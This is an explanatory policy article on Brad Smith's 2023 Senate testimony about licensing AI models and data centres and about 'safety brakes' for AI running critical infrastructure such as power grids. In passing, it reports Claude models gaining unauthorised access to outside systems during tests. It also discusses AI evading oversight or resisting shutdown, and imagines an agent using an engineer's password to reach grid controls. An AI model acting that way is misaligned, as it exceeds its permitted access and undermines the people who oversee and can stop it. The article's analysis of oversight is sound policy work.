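# Brad Smith's September 2023 Senate Testimony on AI Licensing and Safety Brakes

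## What was the Senate proposing, and what did Microsoft endorse?

On 12 September 2023 Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, told a subcommittee of the United States Senate how the company thought Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Smith asked for government licences for the most capable AI models and for the data centres that run them. He also wanted the law to require "safety brakes" in AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid. He was responding to a one-page outline for a US AI law that the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had published days before. Smith called the outline "a strong and positive step". He supported much of it in his testimony, but left out some of the parts an AI company would like least.

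### The hearing

The Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the September hearing as the third on AI held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In May, the senators had heard from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The July witnesses included Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

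Smith testified in September alongside two other witnesses, whose opening statements raised very different concerns. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, described uncontrollable general AI as science fiction and warned that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that transparency, bias mitigation and ethical principles are "half measures", useful but too weak to change how companies make money. Smith agreed, using Hartzog's phrase, that this was no time for half measures.

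Microsoft had a stake in nearly every part of such a law. It sold AI products, including the chatbot Bing Chat and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and rented out computing power through Azure, its cloud business. It was also OpenAI's main backer. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, after earlier ones in 2019 and 2021, but stressed that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI. OpenAI developed GPT-4, then the best-known AI model, on a supercomputer in Iowa that Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use, as Smith (2023) had explained in *Governing AI* that May.

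In this debate, a *developer* builds an AI model or system, and a *deployer* uses it. For example, a bank that screens mortgage applicants with another firm's model is a deployer. Smith told the senators that Microsoft was both a developer and a deployer.

### The five parts, and Smith's answer to each

Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework as a single page with five headings: licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and consumer and child protection. Under each heading, the senators wrote a few sentences on what Congress should do, none of them in statutory language. Blumenthal told the hearing that he and Hawley had circulated the framework to draw criticism.

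**Licensing.** Blumenthal and Hawley wanted companies to register with a new independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators feared that the body would come to serve the companies it regulated.

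Smith backed both the licensing regime and the independent body, while noting that "hugely important details" remained to be settled. His detailed case for licensing models covers only what he called *highly capable* models, which are general-purpose systems at the frontier with billions of parameters and internet-scale training data. They can handle a wide range of tasks from the start, and even their makers may discover their limits only after release. Smith wrote that most other models do one discrete task and need no new legislation. A facial recognition system would seem to belong to this second group, but Smith also spoke of licensing high-risk uses, both elsewhere in his written testimony and aloud.

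He also suggested that the oversight body might best monitor new technology "in partnership with licensees". Microsoft expected to hold a licence itself, so the suggestion fits poorly with the senators' worry about regulatory capture. Smith did not mention the conflict-of-interest rules or the attorneys general.

**Legal accountability.** This part concerns Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. In the U.S. Senate record of the May hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham explains that someone slandered on a billboard can sue the slanderer but not the company that owns the billboard. The analogy fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model composes the words. Altman told Graham that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI.

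Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Smith wrote that Congress should "replace Section 230 with new approaches" better suited to the technology. The two positions are close, but removing Section 230's protection would let an injured person go to court under ordinary law, while the effect of replacing it would depend on the new rules, which Smith did not describe.

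The senators also wanted a private right of action, which would let people harmed by an AI system sue the company themselves instead of waiting for a regulator to act. Blumenthal called such rights "very, very important" in his opening statement. Smith's written testimony does not discuss them. He did write that people affected by harmful AI deserve protection under the rule of law, and that agencies and courts should enforce existing statutes, but neither point settles who may sue. The omission does not show that he opposed the provision, but it was arguably the one with the most open-ended cost for an AI company, and Hartzog had just told the hearing that checklists are no substitute for "meaningful liability".

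**National security.** The framework called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia, other adversaries and gross violators of human rights. Smith's written testimony supported this in only one sentence, on "a new generation of export controls". Under questioning, he added that Washington might let NVIDIA sell chips to a country it had concerns about if they went into a licensed data centre run by a trusted company that knew its customers and blocked certain uses. Dally answered that buyers who cannot get American chips will get them elsewhere, and that software engineers will follow.

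Hawley was more interested in Microsoft's own business in China, and pursued it in written questions after the hearing. Smith (2023) replied that Microsoft does not track AI spending by region and that it had rejected all 25 legal requests from Chinese law enforcement in 2021 and 2022. When asked at the hearing whether an engineer in China could see an American child's Bing Chat data, Smith had said "I don't believe so". He was more guarded in writing, explaining that engineers outside the United States have no standing access to chats linked to names, but may obtain chat data without the account details when an engineering task requires it.

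The Senate proposal's transparency rules would require developers to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate models. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI. Providers would watermark deepfakes, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents.

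Smith welcomed these measures in general terms and discussed one in detail. He wrote that the law could require deployers to label AI-made images and audiovisual content, at least where there is a significant risk of harm. This was the "content" in KY3C, his label for three proposed duties: know your customer, know your cloud and know your content. He wrote nothing about disclosing training data, access for researchers or the public database. Omitting the database is odd, because in May he had promised Microsoft's support for a national registry of high-risk AI systems that the public could inspect.

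**Consumers and children.** The senators wanted "safety brakes", by which they meant notice that an AI is making a decision and a right to human review. Smith used the term for a way to switch the system off. The senators also wanted to give people control over how AI systems use their personal data and to set "strict limits" on generative AI involving children. Smith endorsed protecting privacy, civil rights and "the needs of children" but proposed nothing specific for children.

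Bing Chat was open to users from the age of 13, and Hawley pressed Smith to raise the limit and verify ages properly. Smith supported the heading but would not commit on the spot to this request, the only strict limit anyone put to him. He argued that an eighth grader should be able to get help with algebra. In his written answers, he defended the age of 13 on the same ground and added that Microsoft's accounts for younger children could not use the full chatbot.

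### What Smith wanted added

Smith asked the senators to make more room for the benefits of AI, above all in government. He pointed to the governors of California, North Dakota and Virginia, who he thought were ahead of Washington in using AI to improve public services. (Governments are also Microsoft customers.)

He also wanted Congress to build on two things that already existed. One was the set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies, Microsoft among them, had made to the White House in July 2023. As Smith summarised them, the companies promised:

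- to test frontier models with red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to share what they learn about risks;
- to invest in cybersecurity and reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, and research the risks to society.

These promises covered models more capable than GPT-4 and the other systems then on the market, but the senators had named GPT-4 itself as a model whose developer should register. Eight more companies, including NVIDIA, signed up on the day of the hearing. Smith did not offer the commitments as a substitute for law, writing that the risks of frontier models were too important to leave to "self-regulation alone".

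The other foundation was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Smith proposed requiring companies that bid for federal contracts to attest that they had implemented standards based on the guide. The requirement would start with "critical decision systems", meaning AI that can meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, and could widen later. A new office at NIST would advise agencies, and other federal offices would draft standard contract language for voluntary use.

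This was the most practical idea in the testimony because it needed no new regulator. It was also mild, since bidders would vouch for themselves and Microsoft had already committed to following the guide and attesting to customers that it did.

### Where the proposals came from

Most of this was more than three months old. Smith had first proposed the safety brakes, the licences for models and data centres, KY3C and the purchasing rule in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Microsoft published on 25 May 2023. The September testimony condenses that paper, in places almost word for word. In May, according to Communications Daily's *Microsoft President Smith Wants AI Regulator* (2023), Smith wanted President Biden to impose the purchasing rule by executive order, but in September he asked Congress to impose it. The May proposals do not mention Section 230, so the line about it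 was probably a reply to the senators.

On 16 May, Altman had already asked the same subcommittee to consider licensing or registration for AI models above a capability threshold, and had agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to revoke a licence. Nine days later, Smith wrote that Microsoft endorsed Altman's call. Not everyone in the industry agreed. Montgomery told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed, and IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

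At the close of the September hearing, Blumenthal said he could go down the framework and tie its proposals to comments by Altman and other witnesses. Smith's endorsement was therefore less of a concession than it may have looked. On licensing, the senators were proposing something that Microsoft and its closest partner, OpenAI, were already asking for. Microsoft's list in May did not include the private right of action or the rules against capture, and Smith did not take them up in September.

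### What became of the framework

Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted press reports that the framework would form the basis of a bill. But Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to craft a competent AI bill and would more likely take baby steps. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, Smith guessed that some legislation might start to move in 2024.

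The framework did not become law. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a Georgetown database of AI policy, still listed it as proposed in a copy from September 2024. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) described a Congress that had made few gains on AI and had moved from urgency to a hands-off attitude. Senate Republicans backed out of a planned year-end package after the November elections, and Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Commerce Committee, objected even to bills with industry support.

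In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley were about to introduce a different bill, for a federal programme to evaluate AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). Hawley remained critical of existing law, saying in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) that AI corporations "do whatever they want".

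## What did Smith want licensed, and how would a licence work?

Smith proposed two licences, one for highly capable models and one for data centres. He based them on how engineers build AI products, and described the technology as a stack of three layers.

The top layer is applications, the products that people use directly, such as ChatGPT or Bing Chat. Each application relies on a model, the trained system that produces the answers, and the company selling the application often gets that model from another firm. Highly capable models run on cloud infrastructure, meaning data centres with specialised chips and far more computing power than ordinary ones. Smith argued that each layer needs its own rules because different companies manage different parts of the technology.

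For applications, Smith mainly wanted agencies and courts to enforce existing laws. For example, a bank may not turn down a mortgage applicant because of race or gender, whether or not it uses AI to screen applications. Smith admitted that enforcement is harder than it sounds, because most of these laws are older than AI and regulators will have to learn how to apply them. For the highest-risk applications, he also wanted licences.

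### The model licence

The first of Smith's three goals for the model licence was safety. Developers would have to meet "defined safety and security objectives", and he listed steps that a regulator might require. A developer would give notice before a large training run, the computation that produces a model. It would then assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities and have both its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release. The regulator might then restrict how the developer releases the model, depending on the risk, and might require the developer to keep monitoring it afterwards.

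The licence would also set up a channel between developers and the regulator, so that both could act quickly on new safety information. It would support agreements between countries, so that a model evaluated as safe in one would qualify as safe in another. Smith cited the International Civil Aviation Organization as a precedent, because its common standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted. Such an arrangement would spare Microsoft repeated approvals, but a careless regulator in one country could approve an unsafe model for all of them.

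Smith did not specify in his written testimony who would set the safety objectives, how well a model would have to perform in testing, or what would happen if it failed. He also wrote nothing about withdrawing a licence, an idea Altman had accepted in May. He was clearer at the hearing, where he compared the licence to a driving licence and said that a company could not release its model "until you pass through that gate".

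### The data-centre licence and KY3C

To get a licence, a data-centre operator would have to meet technical standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture. It would also have to know its customers and be able to stop an AI system controlling critical infrastructure if the system's own safety brake failed.

*Governing AI*, Microsoft's May 2023 paper, is clearer about why data centres should be licensed as well as models. It argues that a regulator could not otherwise enforce the model licence effectively. The supercomputer in Iowa that OpenAI used had more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, and a developer cannot easily hide a project of that size from the company that owns the machines. Microsoft therefore suggested that operators might report any use of computing power large enough to be a training run, so that the regulator could investigate. Smith left this suggestion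 out of his September testimony.

The KY3C duties connect the two licences. "Know your customer" comes from banking, where it helps to expose money laundering. At least for sensitive uses, a cloud operator would have to know who was using a highly capable model, and some developers would have to know their customers too. Under "know your cloud", developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed data centres, which must continually prove that they are protected against attack. A criminal trying to misuse such a model would then have to get past both the developer and the cloud operator. "Know your content", the labelling duty, falls on deployers and has little to do with licensing.

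### How firmly did Smith ask for all this?

Smith's written testimony commits Microsoft to the principle of licensing but to few of the details. His verbs vary a good deal from one proposal to the next:

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Smith's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Model licence | Developers of highly capable models | "appropriate for Congress to consider" |
| Notice of training runs, risk assessments | The same developers | "may require" |
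| Data-centre licence | Cloud operators | "see a role for" |
| Know your customer | Cloud operators, sometimes developers | "might be appropriate" |
| Know your cloud | Developers of highly capable models | "should have an obligation" |
| Know your content | Deployers | "could require" |

Some of this caution is ordinary politeness from a witness commenting on somebody else's outline, but Microsoft had been firmer in May. It wrote then that monitoring after release "will be essential" and that developers' releases "will need to be controlled" according to risk. In September Smith wrote that monitoring "may also help" and that such controls "may be required".

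Smith was also inconsistent about customer checks. He said in one part of the testimony that they might be appropriate, but in another he made them a condition of the data-centre licence. He used the firmest wording of the three KY3C duties for the one that would bring customers to cloud companies like Microsoft.

At the hearing, Smith left out most of his caveats. He said in his opening statement, "Let's require licenses for advanced AI models", and told Blumenthal that licensing was "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios.

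### A licence to deploy

A government can require a licence to train a model, sell it or use it. Smith's written testimony does not specify which he wanted, so Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked him. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith replied that the answer might vary, "but mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy". Developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended.

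Ossoff asked whether "deploy" meant that Microsoft would need a licence to build GPT into Office, or that GPT would need one before anyone could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said he meant a licence for GPT itself. He compared it to a new Boeing plane, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies as safe before United Airlines can buy and fly it. He said a future "GPT-12" would go through something similar before release. To stop the government from slowing everything down, he suggested combining industry standards for training with national regulation and international coordination.

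This was close to what he said in May, when he wanted a regulator to hear about a model's testing "before such a model is deployed", as quoted in GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* The May paper was less consistent, since its text refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, but a chart puts the model licence at deployment and mentions training only under data centres. The senators' outline covered companies *developing* such models.

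The difference matters because a licence to deploy does not stop a dangerous training run. The regulator would know about the run, but Smith did not propose any power to halt it. A trained model can do harm before its release because thieves can copy it, employees can misuse it, and it can behave badly during testing. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The comparison with Boeing is weak here because a model, unlike an airliner, can be stolen by copying a file.

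Timing is also a problem, because the developer would have paid for the training before the regulator could refuse a licence, and so would have strong reason to fight a refusal. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of such licences, concludes that the First Amendment does not rule them out, but due process would require the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

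Approval before release also works best when the regulator knows what the product is and how it can fail. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found that the drug approval system would fit frontier models poorly in several ways. For example, the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. Even a mature system makes mistakes. At the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX to show that other countries follow American aviation standards, but the FAA had certified that aircraft before it crashed.

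Smith's choice still has a practical argument in its favor. Dally told Ossoff that governments can effectively regulate how models are used and deployed but will struggle to regulate their creation, because developers can move abroad. Hawley and Blumenthal later chose to regulate deployment too. Their September 2025 bill would ban companies from deploying advanced models until the models met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

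### Which models would need one?

Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at any given time, or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith called this "one of the critical questions" but did not answer it.

Smith explained the difficulty by comparing two kinds of model. GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, but it is expensive to build, so there will be only a handful of such models and a regulator can keep track of them. An academic at Hartzog's university might use fewer chips and less data to make a small open-source model that does only four things well. If somebody could use that model to create the next pandemic virus, it would need controls too. "Who needs a license?" Smith asked. He did not want a licence that only a few big companies could get, or one that people needed for harmless work.

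In May, Microsoft had suggested that the regulator could start with a threshold based on compute, the amount of calculation used in training, and replace it with one based on dangerous capabilities once researchers could define them. Microsoft admitted that compute was an imperfect measure and would probably not last, as developers find ways to get more capability from less compute. Smith's virus example shows how a compute threshold could fail, because the academic's model would fall below any threshold set for frontier systems. Neither threshold appears in the September testimony.

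Dally suggested basing the rules on how a model is used instead, with strict rules for one that chooses medical procedures but not for one that controls a building's temperature. That is sensible for hospitals and landlords, but it is unlikely to stop someone trying to make a virus, who probably wouldn't apply for a licence.

Supporters of licensing accepted that a law would have to settle this. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* called for specific criteria in the legislation, with thresholds that the oversight body would adjust as it learned more. The advocacy group mainly argued that nobody can foresee what future systems will be able to do, so risk management "cannot be optional". Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned, however, that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule is not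 straightforward, and in some cases may not be technically feasible.

### Would licensing protect Microsoft?

The most obvious objection is that big companies can afford licences and small ones cannot. GeekWire pointed out that Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on the governance of new technologies. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went further in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, writing that restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies "only benefits incumbents". Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally*, said that AI tools should be widely available and "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". (NVIDIA sells chips to all of them, and to their would-be competitors.)

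Microsoft stood to gain in two ways: it could meet the requirements of a model licence more easily than a start-up could, and "know your cloud" would send developers to licensed data centres like its own. Customer checks might also show Microsoft who was using a rival's model on its machines. The company had said in May that it still had to be decided who should collect and keep such data.

Microsoft replied, also in May, that licensed data centres need not belong to a giant cloud provider. Developers could choose among several vendors, or build their own facilities if they met the standards. This answers the charge of a legal monopoly, but few start-ups can afford to build a data centre for frontier models.

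Some supporters of licensing had nothing to sell. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice backed a tiered federal system similar to the senators' proposal. Tiers could help smaller companies if the heaviest duties fell only on the riskiest systems. Critics complained that licences would be easy to evade and would shield incumbents, but a licence that is easy to evade gives incumbents little protection. The worst outcome would combine both problems, with honest start-ups paying for compliance while reckless developers ignored the law.

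A highly capable open model could hardly comply with Smith's scheme, because once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can no longer choose which data centre the model runs in, identify every user or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Smith's written testimony mentions the problem in one clause, which lists the effect on open-source models among the "critical consequences" that Congress should consider. At the hearing he said that Microsoft was building safety controls into its data centres for running open models, but these would help only when users chose to run the models at Microsoft. His best defence is that the licence would cover only a small class of frontier models and exclude most open ones, but this depends on the threshold that he could not define.

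### Could a licence become a half measure?

Despite his attack on "half measures", Hartzog supported licensing, provided that Congress combined it with strong liability and with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, called licensing a way to make companies prove they are trustworthy before they enter a market. A duty of loyalty, for example, would forbid a company to serve itself at the expense of the people who depend on its system. He also wanted to ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing.

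Hartzog warned that without such rules, companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into "a managerial box-checking exercise" and carry on with the same business model. Smith's model licence is open to this criticism. Its notices, assessments, tests and monitoring are procedures that a developer could complete without having to change a dangerous product, unless the regulator also set a standard for passing. Smith said that licensing would not be enough by itself, and that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would have to learn to assess AI in their own fields. But he did not address Hartzog's question of whether some systems should exist at all.

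Others doubted that a licence should be the main tool. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* called licensing insufficient, especially if it covered only models above a certain scale. Stanford HAI preferred incident reports and outside audits under government supervision, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a large new bureaucracy. It also feared that an AI "super-regulator" would clash with existing agencies. Smith partly shared that concern, telling Blumenthal that a single agency could not handle everything.

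### Are models too portable to control?

Dally raised a practical objection, telling the senators that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a big USB drive and that a company could train a model in a data centre anywhere in the world. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", he said. Ossoff wondered how anyone could police a small model on an offline device. Hartzog agreed that there are limits, and worried that trying to track everything would require unprecedented surveillance. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the necessary monitoring "Orwellian" and doubted that China would follow the same rules.

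Microsoft had conceded part of this in May, writing that it was "currently trivial" to move a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) across borders. Smith answered at the hearing that money crosses borders too. He said banks have had to know their customers for 30 years, and that the system, though imperfect, has done "a lot of good" against criminals and terrorists. He expected like-minded governments to coordinate first, with global rules coming later, if at all.

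The comparison with banking works better for large data centres than for copied files, because no company checks who is using a stolen model on a private computer. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips in one place and a company that owns them. Dally saw no chokepoint there, but Smith considered the United States the world leader in chips, cloud infrastructure and foundation models. If Smith was right, American regulators had their best chance of control during training, before there was a finished model to copy. At that stage, his proposed licence to deploy would require little more than a notice to the regulator.

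## What is a safety brake, and what would the law have required?

Smith proposed licensing AI models to keep unsafe ones off the market. His other main proposal was that Congress require a safety brake in AI systems that run things people depend on. The brake would be a built-in means of detecting unintended behaviour while the system is in use, and of disengaging the AI or switching it off.

Smith explained the idea by comparing it to the brakes on lifts. As he told the story in May, people in the 1850s thought lifts were too dangerous to ride in. Then Elisha Otis cut the cable of his lift in front of a crowd at the New York World's Fair, and a brake caught the car. City building codes later made such brakes compulsory. Smith also pointed to circuit breakers, the emergency brakes on school buses and the collision avoidance systems in aircraft. In September, he repeated these examples and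 said the principle behind them was that when a technology's failure could cause significant or widespread harm, the law should often require suppliers to install a backup safety system and make sure that people can use it.

These devices work in different ways, though. A lift brake and a circuit breaker act automatically, each in response to a simple physical condition, such as a slack cable or too much current. The emergency brake on a bus needs a driver to pull it. Collision avoidance systems instruct pilots to climb or descend, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. No simple physical condition marks "unintended behaviour" in an AI system, so somebody must define the term before a machine can detect it, and Smith offered no definition.

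### The four requirements, applied to a power grid

Smith wanted the law to have at least four components. An AI system that balances supply and demand on a regional power grid shows how they would work together. At every moment, power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using. If supply and demand differ too much, equipment disconnects to prevent damage, which can cause a blackout. Suppose a utility buys an AI controller that forecasts demand and sends new instructions to power stations and batteries every few seconds, without human approval.

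Regulators would first decide which systems needed brakes. Smith suggested that they start with highly capable AI systems that met four criteria:

- they take decisions or actions that affect large-scale networks;
- they process or direct physical inputs and outputs;
- they operate at least semi-autonomously;
- their failure would pose a significant risk of large-scale harm.

The grid controller meets all four, but it might not be "highly capable" in Smith's sense. A small model trained only on electricity data could black out a region just as well as GPT-4 could. At the hearing, Smith dropped this restriction and asked for brakes on "any AI application or system that controls critical infrastructure", which is the better rule. (The official record spells them "safety breaks".)

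The controller's developer would then have to build in the brake. Smith left the design open because it would vary from system to system. On a grid, the brake might check each instruction against fixed limits and cut the AI's connection to the power stations if an instruction exceeded them.

As the deployer, the utility would have to test the controller periodically and monitor it. It would also have to prove that its staff could operate the brake and that the system remained under human control at all times. This requirement is stricter than Smith's rule for federal contractors, who would only have to vouch for their own compliance. He did not say who would judge the proof, or what would happen to a utility that failed.

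Finally, the controller could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator would need its own means of intervening so that it could cut the AI off if the first brake failed. In May, Smith wrote that a utility could build such a data centre and qualify for the licence itself. That would help utilities that do not want to depend on Microsoft, but it would also give them control of both brakes, and one mistake or cyberattack might disable both. An outside cloud company would be more independent, but its engineers would probably not know when a power station was getting a bad instruction. Smith expected "close and regular coordination" between the utility, the data centre and the regulators, but he did not say which of them would give the order to stop.

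Smith was also less strict when he spoke. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Ossoff that AI controlling critical infrastructure should have safety systems at "one, two, or all three levels" of the technology, so a single brake could be enough.

### The senators' brakes were for something else

Smith wrote that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework "recognizes this critical role" for safety brakes. The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office would have required safety brakes from companies that deploy AI in "high-risk or consequential situations", but its examples of them were notice of AI decisions and a right to human review.

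The senators' version would protect a person from an unfair decision. If a bank's AI turned down a mortgage application, the applicant would learn that AI was involved and could ask an employee to review the decision. Shutting down the bank's whole system would do little to help the applicant, and the bank would have no reason to do it. Smith's version would protect the public from an AI system that is failing. A right to human review would not help if that system ran a power grid, because the power would be out before anyone could file a request.

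The word "including" in the senators' text allowed for other kinds of brake, so Smith may not have misread it. But a law would have needed both rules, with a separate definition for each. Nobody raised the difference at the hearing, and no senator asked Smith how his brakes would work.

### A grid cannot just lose its controller

The lift is a favourable example for safety brakes because a stopped lift is safe and its passengers can wait. In functional safety, the engineering discipline behind automatic protection systems, a *safe state* is the condition that equipment must reach after a fault so that it does no harm. For some machines that means switching off, but others have to keep working, at least in a reduced way, because stopping is itself dangerous.

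A power grid is in the second group. If the brake disconnects the AI controller, customers keep using electricity, and something else must set how much the power stations produce. The fallback could be a conventional control program, with staff who can take over by hand. As a last resort, automatic switches could cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. All of this costs money to maintain. A utility that has relied on its AI for years may have stopped maintaining the old software, and its staff may be out of practice.

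Smith's four components include no such fallback. In May he cited system safety as a "well-established discipline" and wrote that a brake might slow something down instead of halting it. His requirement that systems "avoid unintended consequences" could also cover a safe handover, if a regulator read it broadly. But the only actions he listed were to disengage or deactivate the AI. His second brake doesn't solve this problem either, because cutting off the controller from the data centre would leave the grid in the same position as the first brake would. His best analogy for a grid was collision avoidance, which steers the aircraft and keeps it flying, and he could have developed it further.

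A brake can also be too sensitive. If it disconnects a controller that is working properly on a hot afternoon when the grid is under strain, it may cause a blackout. Regulators would therefore have to limit false alarms as well as missed faults.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Dally proposed a simpler safeguard, telling Blumenthal that any critical application, such as the power grid, should have a human between the AI's output and the harm it could do. This could work for slow decisions, such as whether to start up a power station the next morning, but not for a controller that sends instructions every few seconds. An operator could not check them all, and approving them unread would add little safety.

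Smith's brake lets the AI act alone until something goes wrong, so its effectiveness depends heavily on whether the fault is noticed. People can miss faults even in ordinary software. In August 2003, the alarm system in an Ohio utility's control room failed, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that they were missing warnings. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An AI controller's mistakes could be harder to notice if they looked like reasonable responses to unusual demand. The brake would then have to act automatically on fast faults, while staff handled slower ones. Smith's requirement to test the brake under working conditions would help show whether staff could do this.

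In May, Microsoft also considered whether an AI might work around its own brakes. It cited outside experts from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tests AI models, who had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude incapable of evading human oversight and becoming hard to shut down. Smith accepted that the research would have to continue. The finding was reassuring about two models in 2023, but it is a poor basis for a permanent rule. A brake that the AI cannot reach or alter, such as a separate physical switch, would be safer than one that is part of the same software.

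### Agents and other indirect routes

Smith's criteria fit an AI system deployed to control a power grid. They fit less well with AI agents, which are general-purpose models that carry out tasks by using other software. A utility might give its office staff an agent to write reports and fix computer problems. These tasks do not involve controlling anything physical, and Microsoft's May paper described employee productivity tools as low risk. But if the agent can use an engineer's password, it may be able to change the settings of the system that runs the grid. This risk is not purely theoretical, because the Institute for Law & AI reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

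Many small systems could also add up to a large one. Dally gave AI that controls a building's temperature as an example of a harmless system, which is true for a single building. But if the same model ran the heating in 100,000 buildings and switched it all on at once, the surge in demand would strain the power grid. No single building would pose a "significant potential risk of large-scale harm", so a regulator who looked at each one separately would require no brakes.

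A regulator could deal with both cases by asking what an AI system can reach, as well as what its owner bought it for. Smith's first criterion, about actions "affecting large-scale networks", is broad enough to allow this, but a system also had to meet the other three.

Smith acknowledged that in 2023 "relatively few" AI systems had the kind of control that would call for a brake, but he thought Congress should write the rules before they became common. Acting early would have let developers build brakes into new designs, which is much cheaper than adding them to controllers that utilities already rely on. But regulators would have had few real cases from which to learn what a good brake looks like.

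### Europe's stop button

In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Microsoft connected its proposal to European law. It described the debate on controlling AI in infrastructure as "already underway in Europe", where developers of high-risk systems would become responsible for safety measures.

The European Union's AI Act now contains the closest equivalent to Smith's brake. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. Article 14 improves on Smith's version by mentioning a safe state, although an AI system that halts safely is not quite the same as a grid that runs safely without it. The Act does not require a licensed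 data centre or a second brake at the data centre.

It is less clear whether the Act would cover the grid controller. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that AI used in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating is high-risk when it serves as a "safety component". In July 2026 the EU narrowed that term. The new text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A developer might market the grid controller as a way to cut costs, but a long blackout endangers hospital patients, so the controller should probably count as a safety component.

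A lawyer could still argue the opposite. The original Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. A grid needs balancing to function, so a system that balances it may not qualify. The Commission's example, a fire-alarm control system in a cloud computing centre, fits that narrower description. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the July change is meant to stop the high-risk category from growing beyond what the risks justify. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, which analyses the Commission's draft guidelines, calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway".

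The duty is not yet in force either. The July amendments moved the date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). McCann FitzGerald says systems in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs its controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the stop button.

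### Montana's shutdown rule, and how it disappeared

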